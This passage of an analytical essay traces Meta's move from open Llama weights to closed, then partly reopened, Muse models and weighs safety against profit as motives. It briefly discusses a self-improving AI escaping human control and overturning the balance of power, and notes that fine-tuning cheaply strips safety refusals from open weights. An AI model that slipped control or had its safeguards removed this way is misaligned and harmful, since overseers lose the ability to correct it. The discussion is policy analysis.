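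The two published models disappointed many developers. Meta had entered a specially tuned version of one on a popular public leaderboard, where it came second, but nobody could download that version. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the benchmark questions, which Meta denied. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then reorganised its AI laboratories, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI in June, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer.

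On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", but said it would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder took the statement as a sign that Meta did not plan to release its most advanced AI.

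On Meta's earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's thinking had not particularly changed. He said it had always published some models and not others, and he expected it to keep sharing leading open ones. But he gave a second reason Meta might not publish some models. Some were now so large that few outsiders could run them, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help competitors. He also repeated the safety concern, so about a year after the letter he had again raised both of the conditions he had mentioned to Patel.

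Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted that it was also the first Meta model without open weights. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta told Fortune (2026) and others that it had rebuilt its methods over nine months and could now match the stronger downloadable Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing power. That saving would be valuable to competitors, although published weights reveal only part of how a developer achieved it.

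Meta described the closure as temporary, at least for the Muse family as a whole. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quoted a post in which Zuckerberg said the family would include "new open source models". Developers who had built on Llama were still uneasy.

In July Meta began offering Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through its own service. Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026) reported that Muse Spark already powered a wide range of tasks across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta charged less than its main rivals, whose pricing Zuckerberg criticized as "very extreme", with "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* explains that Meta can fund its models with advertising, so it can afford low prices more easily than a company that relies on subscriptions and access fees.

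This is close to the situation Zuckerberg had described to Patel, in which the model is the product. In his 2024 letter he could argue that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta hardly sold access to models. By the summer of 2026 Meta was selling access, and anyone who could download Muse Spark had less reason to pay Meta for it.

### The essay of August 2026

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that people should judge every risk from AI by its effect on the balance of power. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while being wrong, but he expects trials to be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He makes the same argument about hacking and business, and concludes: "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence."

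Releasing weights matters less in the essay than in the letter. Zuckerberg wants superintelligence to reach everyone, by means that include free versions for billions of people, low prices and a private mode in which Meta can't see a user's data. A closed model can provide all of these. He separately defends open source as a force against centralisation and promises that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". By saying "some", he repeats the reservation he had expressed to Patel.

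Zuckerberg also changed his account of how defenders win. In the letter, he gave them the same models as attackers and more computers, but in the essay he expects them to have more advanced models too "in some cases". He proposes that leading laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. Mowshowitz had objected in 2024 that Zuckerberg was giving up the defenders' advantage. This proposal restores some of it without requiring Meta to publish any weights.

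He urges humility about biological weapons because there are few precedents for judging the danger. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would regulate physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for harmful cases is a weaker safeguard than the one in Meta's framework, which calls for withholding a model because of what it can do, before anyone has used it. Once a model's weights are public, Meta can change its policy only for later models.

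In trade, as in biology, Zuckerberg would restrict physical things but not knowledge. He defends distillation, although the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against distillation. Zuckerberg replied that all AI models derive from human knowledge, and that people should remain free to "learn from anything you can observe". He fears that American open models will fall further behind if only American laboratories obey strict data rules. But he supports export controls on chips, which he thinks have slowed foreign laboratories.

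The principle does not address Anthropic's main complaint, which was about fraudulent accounts. A company can believe that anyone may learn from a model's answers and still object to people who lie to get them. Meta also stood to gain from looser rules, because a lab that is catching up can learn more from its rivals' models than they can from its own.

Zuckerberg writes about losing control of AI at far greater length than he had in 2024. He accepts that a system able to improve itself could upset the balance he relies on. In theory, he writes, it might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. Suppose that it runs on a share *s* of the world's computing power and nobody else has the improvement. It then matches everyone else combined when

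100 × *s* = 1 − *s*

which gives *s* = 1/101, or just under 1%. Zuckerberg's main remedy is for companies to build enough computing power that the great majority of it can work on people's own goals. On his own figure, even a majority of 99% would fall just short. The balance would then depend on how quickly other laboratories learned the same trick. He expects competitors to copy innovations within months, but a system that improves itself might not wait that long.

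He also expects popularity to show that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend, has been solved. He reasons that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so if billions do adopt them, the agents must be aligned with their users. But people can trust a product that is bad for them, such as the imagined companion app in an earlier section. An agent that serves its user perfectly may also harm somebody else.

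### Who decides, and what the critics said

Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent board would therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This gives Patel more of what he asked for in 2024, since a group other than management would check the decision. But Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. He half acknowledges this limit by calling Meta a "founder-controlled company".

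A critic in Tech Policy Press agreed with Zuckerberg that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has gone badly in the past, but noted that he had laid off thousands of people at Meta and that his 2023 plan for a leaner company had not mentioned ethics or human rights. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay "a shareholder letter dressed up as a humanitarian manifesto". He argued that Zuckerberg rejects his rivals' gloom but keeps the assumptions that make that gloom valuable to investors, above all that superintelligence is near. The marketing site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay's 6,542 words and no mention of advertising, which pays for Meta's AI.

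Unlike some other critics, Matt Lane, senior policy counsel at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, though "annoyingly out of touch on his best day."

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had disputed the essay's underlying assumption more than a year earlier. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argued that people could not keep control of AI that was more capable than they were in every respect, whoever built it. If he is right, giving everyone a superintelligent agent would leave power with the agents instead of sharing it among people. In that case, companies should build powerful tools that stay under human direction and stop short of superintelligence.

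Zuckerberg answers that many agents with different owners would check one another. That could work against a single rogue system, but it is less convincing if most of the agents share the same fault, which is likely when millions of them run on copies of a few models. Aguirre has to explain how governments would stop every company and country from going further, and he proposes legal limits on computing power that no government has adopted.

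### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta released a model called Muse Glimmer on the day of the essay. It has 30 billion parameters, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, and Meta distilled it from a larger model that it kept closed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use the model for any purpose. Apache 2.0 has none of the conditions that the Open Source Initiative had objected to in Llama's licence, such as the 700-million-user limit and the list of forbidden uses.

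Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much stronger model, within a few weeks, but doing so took a little over nine weeks. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that the weights were available, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirmed that they came from Muse Spark 1.2.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses about 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, which fits in their combined 1,024 gigabytes. The hospital could therefore keep a far stronger model than Llama 3.1 in a back office, as Zuckerberg promised developers in 2024.

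The terms are less generous than Glimmer's. Meta wrote its own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, so some others will have to pay or ask for permission. As with Llama, Meta's legal department decides who is excluded.

Meta gave the open version extra safety training because it would run outside Meta's controls, and reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. It also said the model met its framework's thresholds for release. But the same post pointed developers to TorchTitan, a training tool from the PyTorch project, for tuning the model further, which can remove refusals, as Ladish's $0.50 experiment showed. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had tested a version with the safety training removed, as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss. It released the weights before publishing a full evaluation report, which it promised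 "soon".

Earlier in October, Meta had unveiled two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models* reported that the larger one scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported that customers can use the Wonder models only through Meta's service. Meta now restricts access to its best model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs.

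### Whether safety or money explains the changes

Zuckerberg's two conditions usually apply to the same model, because the strongest model is both the most dangerous to publish and the most valuable to sell. Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is therefore consistent with either safety or profit as the motive. Cases where the two motives would have led to different decisions are better evidence of Meta's reasons.

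Muse Spark is the best of these. Meta kept the first version closed in April 2026, then published an improved version in October. If the first version was too dangerous to publish, the improved one was presumably more dangerous. The added safety training does not explain the difference, since users can remove it. A commercial motive easily explains it, because Muse Spark was Meta's best model in April, and by October Meta had Muse Wonder to sell.

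Meta could defend the decision on safety grounds by arguing that strong open models from China were available by October, so releasing another added less risk than it would have in April. Meta's own test results, as reported by Arab48, support this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, although Meta's model was better at choosing and using tools. But this also meant that Meta gave up less by releasing its model, since developers who wanted a free coding model already had a better one.

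Zuckerberg writes in his essay that customers always want the most advanced model, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", but he does not apply this commercial explanation to Meta. In the letter he had argued that publishing any one model would not give away a massive advantage. The two statements are consistent if a company publishes each model only after replacing it with a better one, and Meta did almost exactly that in October.

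Other observers also saw business reasons for the return to open weights. Constellation Research thought Meta had first closed its models to chase OpenAI and Anthropic, and then "read the room" as the cost of running AI rose and companies wanted more control over their models. This is an analyst's inference, and Meta has not published internal discussions that would confirm it. The case of Behemoth also suggests business reasons, since Meta reportedly worried that the model was not good enough.

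Meta's concern about safety was probably at least partly sincere. It wrote down safety thresholds, widened them to cover loss of control and gave its board a role. These steps reduced its freedom and may well have limited what it was willing to publish. But in the cases outsiders can examine, the products Meta had to sell are a better guide to its decisions than its models' capabilities.

Mowshowitz's gloomier prediction, that Meta would keep publishing until somebody stopped it, was wrong. Newsom vetoed the California bill, and the law that the state passed in its place in 2025 requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not forbid them to publish weights. Meta held back its best models anyway, so Mowshowitz's more hopeful reading was closer to what happened. Zuckerberg may have been sincere in July 2024 and changed his mind when Llama 4 disappointed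 and new models became more expensive. Meta's later decisions are evidence about how firmly he held the view, and they give developers a good reason not to assume that the next model will be free.

Meta's release of Muse Spark is poor evidence about whether Zuckerberg was right that open models are safer. Researchers would have needed model weights to trace emergent misalignment inside small open models even if Meta had never released another open model. A vaccine would take just as long to reach people even if Zuckerberg had kept every promise in the letter. Critics who answer his safety argument by pointing to Muse Spark have shown only that Meta acts in its own interests, as Zuckerberg told Patel it would.

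Some of the letter's claims are about Meta itself, though, and Meta's conduct is the best evidence for judging those. Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama cost Meta no revenue, and that Meta gained more from an open ecosystem than from keeping its models to itself. Both claims were plausible in 2024, when Meta had almost nothing to sell. Meta now sells access to Muse Wonder, so it evidently no longer believes either claim is true of its best model.

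Outsiders could also learn of a danger if Meta withheld a model because of a test result and published the result. They cannot examine an unreleased model, so they would have no other way to discover the danger. This would require Meta to give its reasons for keeping a model closed as well as for releasing one.
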